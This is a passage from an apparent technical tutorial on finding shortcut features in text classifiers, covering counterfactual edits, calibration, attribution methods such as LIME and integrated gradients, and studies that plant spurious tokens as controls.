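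Removing a word and retraining differs from testing a classifier on new data. When Verma removed the agency's name from the articles and retrained, F1 fell by only half a point. This doesn't show that the original classifier relied little on the name, because the retrained one could learn other signs of the same source. Deleting the name only from the test articles would have measured how much the original classifier relied on it.

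Texts that appear in both the training and test sets can distort any of these comparisons. In the uncleaned news collection, 19% of the articles in a random test set also appeared word for word in the training set. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) reports the effect of such duplicates on sorting purchases into detailed product categories. A naive Bayes classifier was right on 56.0% of the items whose text had appeared in training and 31.9% of the items with new text. Its overall accuracy of 45.9% is a poor estimate for either group. A nearest-neighbour classifier on sentence embeddings had a similar gap, at 53.9% and 34.8%. A help desk that receives the same automatic message many times should remove the copies before it splits the data.

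Researchers can also plant a shortcut to see whether a test would find it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) inserts an artificial token matched to the category before every "the", "a", "of" or similar word, so that the signal repeats throughout the text. The test data reverse the link between token and category. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to a quarter of the examples in MultiNLI and made 90% of those neutral. A planted shortcut is useful as a control, because a test that misses a strong one could easily miss a real one, but it doesn't show whether the help desk's classifier uses "ticket".

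### Good calibration doesn't rule out shortcuts

A classifier's confidence might seem to be another clue. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the texts it labels with 80% confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / n) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

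ECE stands for expected calibration error, n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total number of predictions.

A classifier that relies on the footer would easily pass this calibration check. If it gives billing a probability of almost 100% whenever "ticket" appears four times, its calibration error on those messages in a random test set is close to zero.

Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, found that real models can be well calibrated while relying heavily on keywords. They fine-tuned five neural language models on eight datasets and identified the words that contributed most to each prediction. They counted a prediction as a shortcut if those words were also in the top 5% for the predicted category by local mutual information (LMI). On AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, between 92% and 97% of predictions met this definition, yet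 every model had a calibration error of only 0.01.

They also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their figures don't support this consistently. On a hate-speech dataset, the share of shortcut predictions was again between 92% and 95%, while calibration errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.48. On TREC, a question-classification dataset, BERT had both the highest share of shortcut predictions (97.4%) and the worst calibration error (0.39).

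The study's definition of a shortcut is also very broad. It includes "awesome" in a positive review and "president" in a story about world politics, though both words are relevant to their categories. The study is stronger evidence that calibration and keyword use can vary independently than that well-calibrated models are especially unreliable.

### Editing the suspect word

A counterfactual edit that changes the suspect word but not the correct category gives more direct evidence. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test. For example, replacing "ticket" with "case" in the footer should not change the prediction. A sensitivity test makes the smallest edit that should change the category, such as replacing "invoice" with "password" in a short question, and checks that the prediction changes to match. Developers need both tests because a classifier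 that gave every message the same label would pass every invariance test.

The message from the customer who quoted five old footers contained "down" once and "ticket" ten times, and naive Bayes calculated that billing was 51 times as probable as outage. If "ticket" appears only twice, as in a normal outage message, it adds 2 × ln 2 = 1.39 for billing, against 3.00 from "down" for outage. Outage is then five times as probable as billing. The customer is reporting the same fault in both versions, so the first prediction depended on the repeated word.

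Cutting the occurrences of "ticket" to two is a better test than deleting the word, because every real message contains it at least twice. The logistic regression described earlier scored a message as w × (f − 3), where f is the number of times "ticket" occurs. A message with two occurrences scores −w, like any outage message, but a message with none scores −3w, which is more extreme than anything in the training data. If the word were deleted, a big change in the prediction would partly reflect how unusual the edited message is.

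The edit can also change more than intended. Deleting four whole footers removes their other words too, any of which might have changed the prediction. Deleting only "ticket" avoids this, but if the classifier uses length-normalised counts, the values of all the remaining words rise slightly. As a control for such side effects, one could delete eight occurrences of a footer word that is equally common in every category and check that the prediction does not change.

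Counting label flips misses cases where the classifier relies on a word but the word doesn't decide the label. An ordinary billing message contains "invoice" once and "ticket" four times, which together make billing 320 times as probable as outage. If two of the four "ticket"s are deleted, billing is still 80 times as probable. The label stays the same, and the probability of billing (ignoring the account category) falls only from 99.7% to 98.8%, even though half of the footer's evidence is gone. When the classifier is confident, log-odds show this reliance much more clearly than probability does, because each deleted "ticket" lowers the log-odds of billing by 0.69 in every message.

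With a linear classifier, a developer can calculate these changes for a whole test set from the weights, without writing new messages. Testing a neural model requires editing the texts themselves, and researchers now apply this method to large language models too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) edits prompts and measures how often a model's behaviour changes. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range. An edit counts as effective if it moves the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moves it by 15 or less. The paper uses these measurements to check explanations of the behaviour, because explanations can be convincing but wrong.

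Words such as "not" need a different test because a classifier should use them but never rely on them alone. This test uses texts that keep the word and change what surrounds it. Joshi and colleagues use sentence pairs with many words in common to show that such tests can be misleading. For example, "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. RoBERTa correctly rejected entailment for 56.2% of pairs of this general kind from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on shared words, compared with 93.6% of pairs from MultiNLI with similarly high overlap. The HANS pairs also involve grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with shared words.

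### Finding patterns and testing them automatically

So far, someone has had to suspect a word before testing it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate both the search and the test in *UNMASK*. They gave the language model GPT-4o 5,000 examples from MultiNLI in small batches, without their labels, and asked it for surface patterns that shouldn't matter to the task. GPT-4o wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One rule checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation from a fixed list, such as "never" or "don't". Another checks whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise, a pattern that could not be found by ranking single words.

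GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code, and after corrections and the removal of near-duplicates, 172 patterns remained.

Next came a statistical filter. For each pattern and category, the software counted how often they occurred together and applied Fisher's exact test, which uses the same kind of counting as the permutation test. With 172 patterns and three categories there are 516 tests, so about 26 would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if no pattern had any real tie. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

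p(i) ≤ (i / m) × 0.05

and accepts that result and all those before it. Here i is the position in the list and m is the number of tests. The procedure aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results to 5%.

The odds of the category also had to be at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern was present (an odds ratio of at least 1.5). The pattern then had to pass again on the 30% of examples the researchers had held back. They dropped patterns found in more than 90% of a category's examples, since these might be part of what the category means. Finally, they grouped patterns that tended to occur together and kept the ten best, giving equal weight to odds ratio, how much of the category they covered and how well they predicted it.

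Up to this point, the procedure had examined only the data. The screening test brings in the classifier and looks at examples where the pattern points to the wrong category. It compares two rates:

P(predicts y | pattern present, true category is not y)

P(predicts y | pattern absent)

If the first is significantly higher, the pattern goes on to the editing stage. All ten patterns passed this screening for both BERT and RoBERTa.

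In the last stage, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct category. The code confirmed that the pattern had gone, and Qwen3-32B judged the category of the new version without seeing the intended answer. If a rewrite failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. For each accepted pair, the researchers calculated

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text)

where p(y | text) is the classifier's probability for the category tied to the pattern. They counted the classifier as relying on the pattern if this probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01.

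### What UNMASK found

The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten MultiNLI patterns and RoBERTa on six, with the same conclusions in all three training runs. The table shows five of the ten patterns, with average changes in probability for BERT.

| Pattern | Tied to | Odds ratio | Change in points | Edited pairs | Reliance confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | both models |
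| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | both models |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | both models |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | neither |

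Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row to argue that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The general point is right, but this is a poor example. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, and the test had just 27 distinct pairs. The average fall was 7.4 points, nearly as large as the 7.9 points for negation, which was tested on 421 pairs and counted as confirmed. By their own calculation, the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so it remains unknown whether the models use this pattern.

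The row above it, with an odds ratio of 5.39, is more convincing. The edits significantly lowered BERT's probability but had practically no effect on RoBERTa's (p = 0.91 in the reported run). Both models had learned from the same data, so a keyword ranking could not have revealed this difference.

On CivilComments, a collection of reader comments used to train toxicity classifiers, the search was much better than a keyword ranking at finding words for identity groups. Six of its ten patterns contained such words, covering six of the eight groups that the benchmark tracks and missing only men and women. The ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) were all insults and covered none of the groups, because PMI is highest for words that appear almost only in toxic comments.

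The edits lowered the predicted probability of toxicity for all ten patterns and both models, by 24 to 67 points. The largest fall came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Calling these words a shortcut would be odd, since insults are one of the main forms of toxicity. UNMASK can show that a classifier relies on a pattern, but a person has to decide whether the classifier should rely on it.

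In sentiment classification, by contrast, BERT relied on none of the tested patterns by the researchers' criterion. The search found ten patterns in each of two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2. Nearly all were lists of words such as "excellent" or "terrible", and the average odds ratios were about 5. Eight patterns in IMDB and five in SST-2 had enough examples to test, and the average change in probability was less than one point.

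Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words express what the task is about. But that would be a reason for the classifier to use the words, so it can't explain why removing them had no effect. More likely, the edits kept each review's opinion but expressed it in other words that BERT could classify equally well. Long reviews also contain many signs of the same opinion, so removing one hardly changes a confident prediction, as with "ticket" in an ordinary billing message. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words in the one training run they tested, though it may still have used them.

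The researchers also ran the search on RewardBench2, a set of prompts with preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, which score answers during chatbot training. In the safety section, refusing a request for personal information was tied to the preferred answer, with an odds ratio of 161. In a section on staying focused, answers of more than 300 words were usually rejected (odds ratio 6.39). In mathematics, a phrase offering to solve the problem step by step was tied to the preferred answer (22.7). In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant.

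These findings apply only to the benchmark, because the researchers didn't test any reward model on it. Some of the patterns may also be legitimate. Refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often the right answer, so an odds ratio of 161 may just mean that the benchmark rewards good behaviour.

### How far to trust the edits

A rewritten sentence differs from the original in more than the pattern. GPT-4o may have to replace most of one sentence to leave the pair with at most two words in common, and the new version may be harder to understand. If the classifier was almost certain before the rewrite, its confidence can also hardly rise. These effects could explain some of the 15-point fall for shared words. A fair control would rewrite the sentence just as heavily but keep the shared words.

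Some edits also change the correct answer. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the category, including 45 of the 50 from MultiNLI. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the classifier labeled those pairs correctly, its probability for contradiction could drop by nearly 100 points on them. That alone would lower the average by almost 10 points, as much as several of the effects in the table. The true figure is probably much smaller, because the reviewer counted borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely", as failures. Repeating the analysis without doubtful pairs would make the results more convincing.

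Other edits remove too little. In the example Ravuru and Srivastava give, the original hypothesis uses "neither" and "no one" to deny that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. The negation rule doesn't list "cannot" or "unknown", so the code counts the pattern as removed even though the sentence is as negative as before. If a classifier relied on negation in general, its output might barely change, and the test would then underestimate that reliance.

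When an example contains several patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once, and each removed pattern gets credit for the whole shift. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this overstates each pattern's contribution. When they removed one pattern at a time on CivilComments, nine of the ten, all except interjections, still passed for BERT. But removing one pattern at a time can understate its contribution. If a comment contains two insults and either is enough to make the classifier label it toxic, removing one will change little, and the classifier will seem not to rely on it.

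The biggest limitation of these tests is that they only work for features a simple rule can describe, such as the number of times "ticket" appears, and not for a text's tone or topic. In the fake-news collection, Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, including "said", "video" and the days of the week, and a classifier still reached an F1 of 0.926. It could recognise a news agency's style from almost any part of an article, so removing even a hundred words would probably have changed few predictions. A better test would compare true and false articles from the same publisher, but the collection doesn't include both from any publisher.

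## Tracing a single prediction back to its words

Attribution starts from a single prediction and scores each word in the text by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. A word can therefore rank near the top even if nobody had thought to check it.

### Linear classifiers

In a linear classifier, a word's contribution is exactly its count times its weight. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), people who work with linear models regularly inspect these products to debug predictions.

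In the customer reply that quoted five old footers, the ten occurrences of "ticket" contributed 6.93 toward billing, and "down" contributed 3.00 toward outage. These contributions, those of the other words, and the constant add up exactly to the log-odds. A developer who sorted the words by contribution would see why the message went to the billing team.

Even here, the scores depend on what the message is compared with. The contribution of 6.93 is relative to a message without "ticket", and the help desk has no such messages. Relative to a normal outage message, which has the word twice, the contribution is 8 × 0.69 = 5.55. The choice of comparison matters more for an ordinary billing message, where "invoice" contributes 3.00 and "ticket" contributes 2.77 relative to a message with no footer, but only 1.39 relative to one with an outage footer.

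### What changes without linearity

In a neural network, a word has no fixed weight because its effect depends on the words around it, so there may be no single right way to divide the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Their own method gives all the credit to the first input because it limits the output. A method that raises the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders gives each input half the credit. They call preferring either division "somewhat subjective".

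Such choices lead explanations to disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the features in the same order.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the classifier with a linear model that only has to be accurate for texts similar to the one being explained. LIME requires access to the classifier's outputs but not its internal workings.

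LIME makes thousands of copies of the text, deletes a random selection of words from each, and records the classifier's probability for the category. Copies that resemble the original more closely get more weight. LIME then selects a small number of words and gives them the scores that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the copies, π(z) is the weight of a copy and f(z) is the classifier's probability. The linear model's prediction, g(z), adds up the scores of the selected words that are still in the copy, usually with a constant.

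Suppose LIME explained an ordinary billing message using only "invoice" and "ticket", and gave every copy of the message the same weight. The probability of billing rather than outage is 99.7% with both words, 95.2% with "invoice" alone, 94.1% with "ticket" alone and 50% with neither. The best linear fit gives "invoice" a score of 0.25 and "ticket" 0.24, which is close to the ratio of their exact contributions. But the fit also predicts a probability of 110% for the complete message, because a straight line can't level off as probabilities do.

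LIME also records only whether a word is present, so it deletes all ten occurrences of "ticket" together. It could show that the classifier sent the customer's message to billing because of the word, but not because of the repetition. Testing the repetition still requires a counterfactual edit that cuts the count to two.

### What people did with LIME's explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a nonlinear support vector machine to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups. It classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier used the names of frequent posters instead.

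They then collected 819 web pages on each subject, and the classifier labeled only 57.3% of them correctly. A second version, trained after they had removed many of the misleading words by hand, scored higher on the web pages (69.0%) but lower on the held-out posts (88.6%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favored the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

People recruited online, who knew a little about religion but were not machine learning experts, generally chose the right classifier. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for at most six posts, with six words per explanation. They did better when an algorithm picked the posts to cover as many influential words as possible than when it picked them at random.

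Another group improved the worse classifier without seeing the web pages. Each person looked at ten posts with their explanations and marked words to delete, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total, people had removed about 200 words on average, and accuracy on the web pages had risen. Participants largely agreed on what to delete.

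"Host" was easy to recognize as a shortcut because it has nothing to do with religion. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) contains a harder case. It applied LIME to naive Bayes classifiers, including one that separated newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography. For one post, LIME picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every trial. The paper describes these words as relevant and says they make the classifier seem very credible. But Sternlight was the surname of a frequent poster on cryptography, and Netcom was an internet provider, so those two words are probably shortcuts, like "keith" and "caltech" in the atheism group.

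### Integrated gradients

Other methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly. In a neural text classifier, these numbers make up the word embeddings. The gradient alone can mislead. For example, if a score rises with the first occurrence of a word and then stays flat, the gradient at two occurrences is zero, even though deleting both would lower the score.

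Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the text:

IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x(i) dα

Here x is the text, b is the baseline (often a text whose embeddings are all zero), F is the classifier's output and i is one input number. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the text. The scores add up to F(x) − F(b). For a linear score, the gradient is the weight, so with an empty baseline each score is again count times weight. In a neural network, most points along the line don't correspond to actual words, and the classifier's output there may mean little.

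### Do the methods find planted shortcuts?

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested attribution on classifiers whose shortcuts they had planted. They inserted invented tokens into reviews and online comments and set the labels to match. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, the token affected the label only if a second token was also present. In the last, the order of two tokens that appeared together determined the label.

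They trained BERT and an LSTM on the original texts plus 20% of these altered ones. Both were almost always right on new texts where only the planted tokens determined the label. Classifiers trained without the planted tokens got half of them right, as expected from guessing. The first classifiers must therefore have been using the planted tokens, and a good attribution method should rank those tokens at the top. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for IMDB film reviews.

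| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 99% | 87% | 96% | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Mean of the gradient | 41% | 38% | 41% | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| Integrated gradients | 99% | 62% | 61% | 100% | 71% | 79% |
| LIME | 99% | 77% | 71% | 100% | 66% | 80% |

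The first two rows use the same gradients. A word's gradient has one value for each dimension of its embedding. Averaging these values lets positive and negative ones cancel, while the gradient's length doesn't depend on their signs. Integrated gradients was just as sensitive to its settings. For BERT with one planted token, it succeeded 99% of the time with a baseline of mask tokens and 28% of the time with a baseline of padding.

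Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient for BERT, but it did badly on the LSTM whenever the shortcut involved two tokens. It seems safer to repeat their procedure on the classifier in question than to trust a general ranking. A method that passes may still miss real shortcuts, because a planted token decides the label every time and most real shortcuts are weaker.

Attribution may also be worse at detecting what is missing from a text than what is present. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied SHAP, another popular method, to features inside the language model GPT-2 instead of to words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 at locating sentiment the researchers had inserted into a text and 0.520 at locating sentiment they had deleted. They conclude that attribution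 shouldn't replace causal tests.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the user doesn't know the spurious signal in advance. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and compared them with normal classifiers.

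When an image contained a tag, attribution highlighted it if the classifier relied on it, but often also if the classifier ignored it. For pictures of dog breeds, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from integrated gradients with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.79 for the classifier that used the tag and 0.77 for the one that didn't. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

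They also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with an attribution map, whether or not they had warned people about possible shortcuts. Explanations made people more doubtful, but led them to clearly reject the classifier only when they had been warned and had a tool that measured reliance on a named concept.

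An earlier experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing explanations, and 25 did afterwards. However, these students had studied machine learning, and the explanation showed little except snow.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than people notice. They trained a program to tell from an attribution map whether an image classifier used a shortcut, and it was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the shortcut. But the program learned from 140 classifiers that the researchers had already sorted by whether they used the shortcut, and a developer with one suspect classifier doesn't have such a set.

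These figures are for images and may not carry over to text, but the false alarms are still a reason not to treat a highlighted word as proof. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar objection to a famous case in which attribution highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark did correlate with the category, but highlighting and correlation together don't establish that attribution can systematically reveal what a classifier has learned.

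The choice of texts to explain also matters, because a word that occurs in only a few messages can't appear in the explanation of any other message. Highlighting words also can't reveal a shortcut such as message length, which doesn't correspond to any particular word.

### Adding the training examples

An explanation of one text also doesn't show which training examples taught the classifier the association. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that first finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction, then scores the words in those examples. If a classifier mistakes the tweet "yo! that's sick" for a toxic one, the method might retrieve "shut up!" from the training data and highlight the exclamation mark.

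One test of combining two kinds of attribution used IMDB reviews that contain a numerical rating, such as "6/10". BERT relied on these ratings to some extent, since replacing them with the opposite extreme changed 38% of its predictions. Integrated gradients alone put a number among the top five words for 78% of the reviews. Six versions of the combined method did so for between 48% and 99%, so combining helped only with the right choice of each kind of attribution.

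On a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, the method's top tokens for misclassified tweets included "!", "@", "white" and "trash". Masking "white" changed the prediction for 33.3% of the tweets that contained it, and masking "!" changed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. Pezeshkpour and colleagues treat all four tokens as seemingly irrelevant, although "white" and "trash" together form an insult that a list of single words doesn't show.

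They also asked nine graduate students to find words they had planted in film reviews. The students found 47.0% of them with the combined method, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 3.7% with influential training examples alone. With so few people, the difference between the first two is uncertain, but entire training reviews clearly helped little.

The method depends on having texts that the classifier mislabels because of the shortcut, and the help desk has none. The students saw only misclassified reviews, from a test set in which the planted words no longer indicated the label.

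### Comparing word scores across datasets

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) try to separate relevant words from shortcuts automatically. They start with BERT's attention scores, which measure how much each word feeds into the summary of the text that BERT uses for classification. They multiply each score by the probability of the predicted category and average the results over the collection. A penalty of λ / log(1 + count), where λ sets its strength, keeps rare words from reaching the top of the ranking by chance. The final list is like a keyword ranking, but it is based on the classifier instead of the labels.

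Next they run the same classifier on a second dataset, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract one from the other. This moves "good" down the list because it matters in both film and restaurant reviews, and moves "Spielberg" up because it matters only in film reviews. They then replace each remaining word with similar ones, such as the names of other directors, and keep the original word on the list only if accuracy changes enough.

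Three people judged whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. The table shows the share they considered shortcuts.

| Reviews | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Businesses (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing datasets added little for film reviews. The method works only if the second dataset shares the relevant words but not the shortcuts, and few datasets meet both conditions. "Delicious" is relevant to restaurant reviews but rare in film reviews, so the comparison would wrongly flag it as a shortcut. Missing a real shortcut seems harder to notice. If two help desks used the same web form, "ticket" would matter in both, and the comparison would wrongly treat it as relevant. Some help desks also have categories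 that no other company uses, so there is no second dataset to compare.

Replacing words with synonyms is meant to keep the test from flagging meaningful words like "delicious" as shortcuts, but it suits classifiers that use embeddings. With a bag-of-words classifier, replacing "invoice" with "bill" could change many predictions, and the test would then flag "invoice" as a shortcut.

Linear classifiers allow a simpler comparison. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which studies detectors of malicious prompts, trains a classifier on several datasets together and then retrains it with each one left out in turn. For every feature, it calculates

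r = min over i of w(−i) / w

where w is the feature's original weight and w(−i) is its weight without dataset i. A value far below 1, or below zero, means that the feature's usefulness depends on a particular dataset. In the paper, the features come from inside a language model, but the same calculation works for words. In the help desk's combined collection of emails and web messages, "regards" would fail, because it is useless within the emails alone.

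### Attention heads that respond to a name

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) looked inside a language model to see how it processes a shortcut. They cut IMDB reviews down to two sentences, centered on an actor's name where possible, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to label them positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they replaced the actor's name with one of two others, one used only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones.

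They then tested the model on about 10,000 new reviews, each with the original actor and with each planted one.

| True sentiment | Actor planted in positive reviews | Original actor | Actor planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points on reviews where the name was associated with the wrong label. The model got nearly all such reviews wrong when planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews. Even when each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time, accuracy fell by 4 points.

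Each layer of GPT-2 has attention heads, which move information between word positions, and a component that processes each position separately. To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review with a planted name and on a copy with a random name. They then swapped the output of one component at a time between the two runs and measured how much the balance between the labels shifted.

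A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest effect. They gave more attention to planted names than to random ones, and their output pushed the model directly towards a label. The first layer supplied much of the information about the name. To check this route, the researchers copied only its signals from a review with the negative actor into the same review with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the actor's effect on accuracy for positive reviews and 69% for negative ones, so other parts of the model must also have contributed.

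Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a decision made before the model has processed the whole input. The heads act at the end of the text, but at the name, GPT-2 has access only to the words up to that point. Anything that pushes towards a label there can't take account of a later remark that the film was dull.

Their method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), traces the push back to individual tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads. It selects the heads whose output clearly favours one label and gives each token the score

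HTA(i) = Σ A(h, i) × LD(h, i)

The sum runs over the selected heads h. A(h, i) is the head's attention from the final position to token i, and LD(h, i) is how far the information at that token would shift the balance between the labels if the head passed it on in full. Their product is similar to count times weight, with attention in place of the count.

The researchers compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients by checking how well each method's scores separated planted names from random ones. HTA and LIME both ranked planted names above random ones more reliably than integrated gradients did. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off, and it needed only one run of the model instead of a thousand or more. In a review without a planted name, HTA also picked out the rating "4/10", to which the other two methods gave little importance.

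The comparison covered only names, so it doesn't show how often HTA would find a planted name among all the words of a review. The scores can also point to the wrong word. If the model gathers the meaning of a whole sentence at its full stop, HTA will highlight the full stop.

Switching off the selected heads greatly weakened the shortcut. The average accuracy loss from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point. Accuracy almost fully recovered on positive reviews with the negative actor, but on negative reviews with the positive actor it was still 11 points lower than with the original actor.

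Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later attention heads can sometimes compensate for switched-off heads. When they planted names in fewer training reviews, more components were involved, and the most important head no longer responded differently to planted names and random ones. Weak shortcuts may therefore be harder to trace to a few heads and to remove by switching those heads off.

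## What embeddings and language models change

Pretraining on a large amount of general text did not prevent GPT-2 from learning to judge film reviews by an actor's name. Pretraining does change which other words are affected when a classifier learns from one word, and it lets the classifier learn shortcuts that word counts can't express.

### Similar words share evidence

The simplest way to use embeddings is to average the vectors of a text's words and train a linear classifier on the result:

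score = b + (1 / n) × Σ f(w) × (u · e(w))

Here n is the number of words in the text, f(w) is how often the word w occurs, e(w) is its vector, and training chooses the vector u and the constant b. Each occurrence of a word adds a fixed amount, u · e(w), as in a bag of words, but training no longer sets that amount separately for each word. If the vector for "bill" is close to the one for "invoice", "bill" counts towards billing almost as much as "invoice" does, even if no training message contained "bill".

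What a classifier learns from a misleading word also carries over to words with similar vectors. If the vectors for "reference" and "ticket" are close, a company that replaced one word with the other in its footer would remove only part of the shortcut.

BERT and later language models calculate a word's vector from the text around it, so "bad" can have a different vector after "not". This corrects an error that no fixed weight can avoid. But training still rewards any feature that helps to predict the labels. It minimises

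loss = −Σ log P(correct category | text)

over the training documents, and if the footer identifies every billing message, using it lowers the loss whatever the representation.

Pretraining on more text may still help. BERT relied on nine of the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested, while RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, relied on six. In the stop-word experiments, BERT applied stop-word patterns from film reviews to Twitter posts less than a network without pretraining did.

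### Fine-tuning moves words to new neighbours

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined how fine-tuning changes a misleading word's vector. They filtered Amazon reviews until every review with "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative, and filtered CivilComments until every comment with "people" was toxic. After fine-tuning RoBERTa on these texts, they gave it one word at a time, averaged the output of its last layer, and looked for the words with the most similar vectors. They repeated this on unfiltered data for words that naturally skew toward one label, such as "Spielberg" in film reviews. The table leaves out swear words.

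| Word | Data | Neighbours before fine-tuning | Neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| movie | filtered | film, music, picture | baffled, flawed, disappointing |
| book | filtered | cook, store, library | benefited, perfect, remarkable |
| people | filtered | women, things, citizens | stupidity, idiots, hypocrisy |
| Spielberg | unfiltered | spiegel, rosenberg, goldberg | exquisite, dedicated, remarkable |
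| Canada | unfiltered | Spain, Australia, Italy | hypocrisy, ridiculous, idiots |

To measure the change, Chew and colleagues compare a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning:

spurious score = (1 / 100) × Σ |p(old neighbour i) − p(new neighbour i)|

where p is the probability of one of the two categories, according to a reference classifier trained on unfiltered data. "Movie" scored 67.4 percentage points and "people" 28.7. When RoBERTa learned from unfiltered texts instead, they scored 0.09 and 2.8.

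"Film" scored only 0.03 in both cases, although it was one of the closest neighbours of "movie" at the start. The filter did not affect reviews that said "film" without "movie", so the training data still contained both praise and complaints with that word. A model applies what it learns about one word to similar words only until the training data distinguish between them.

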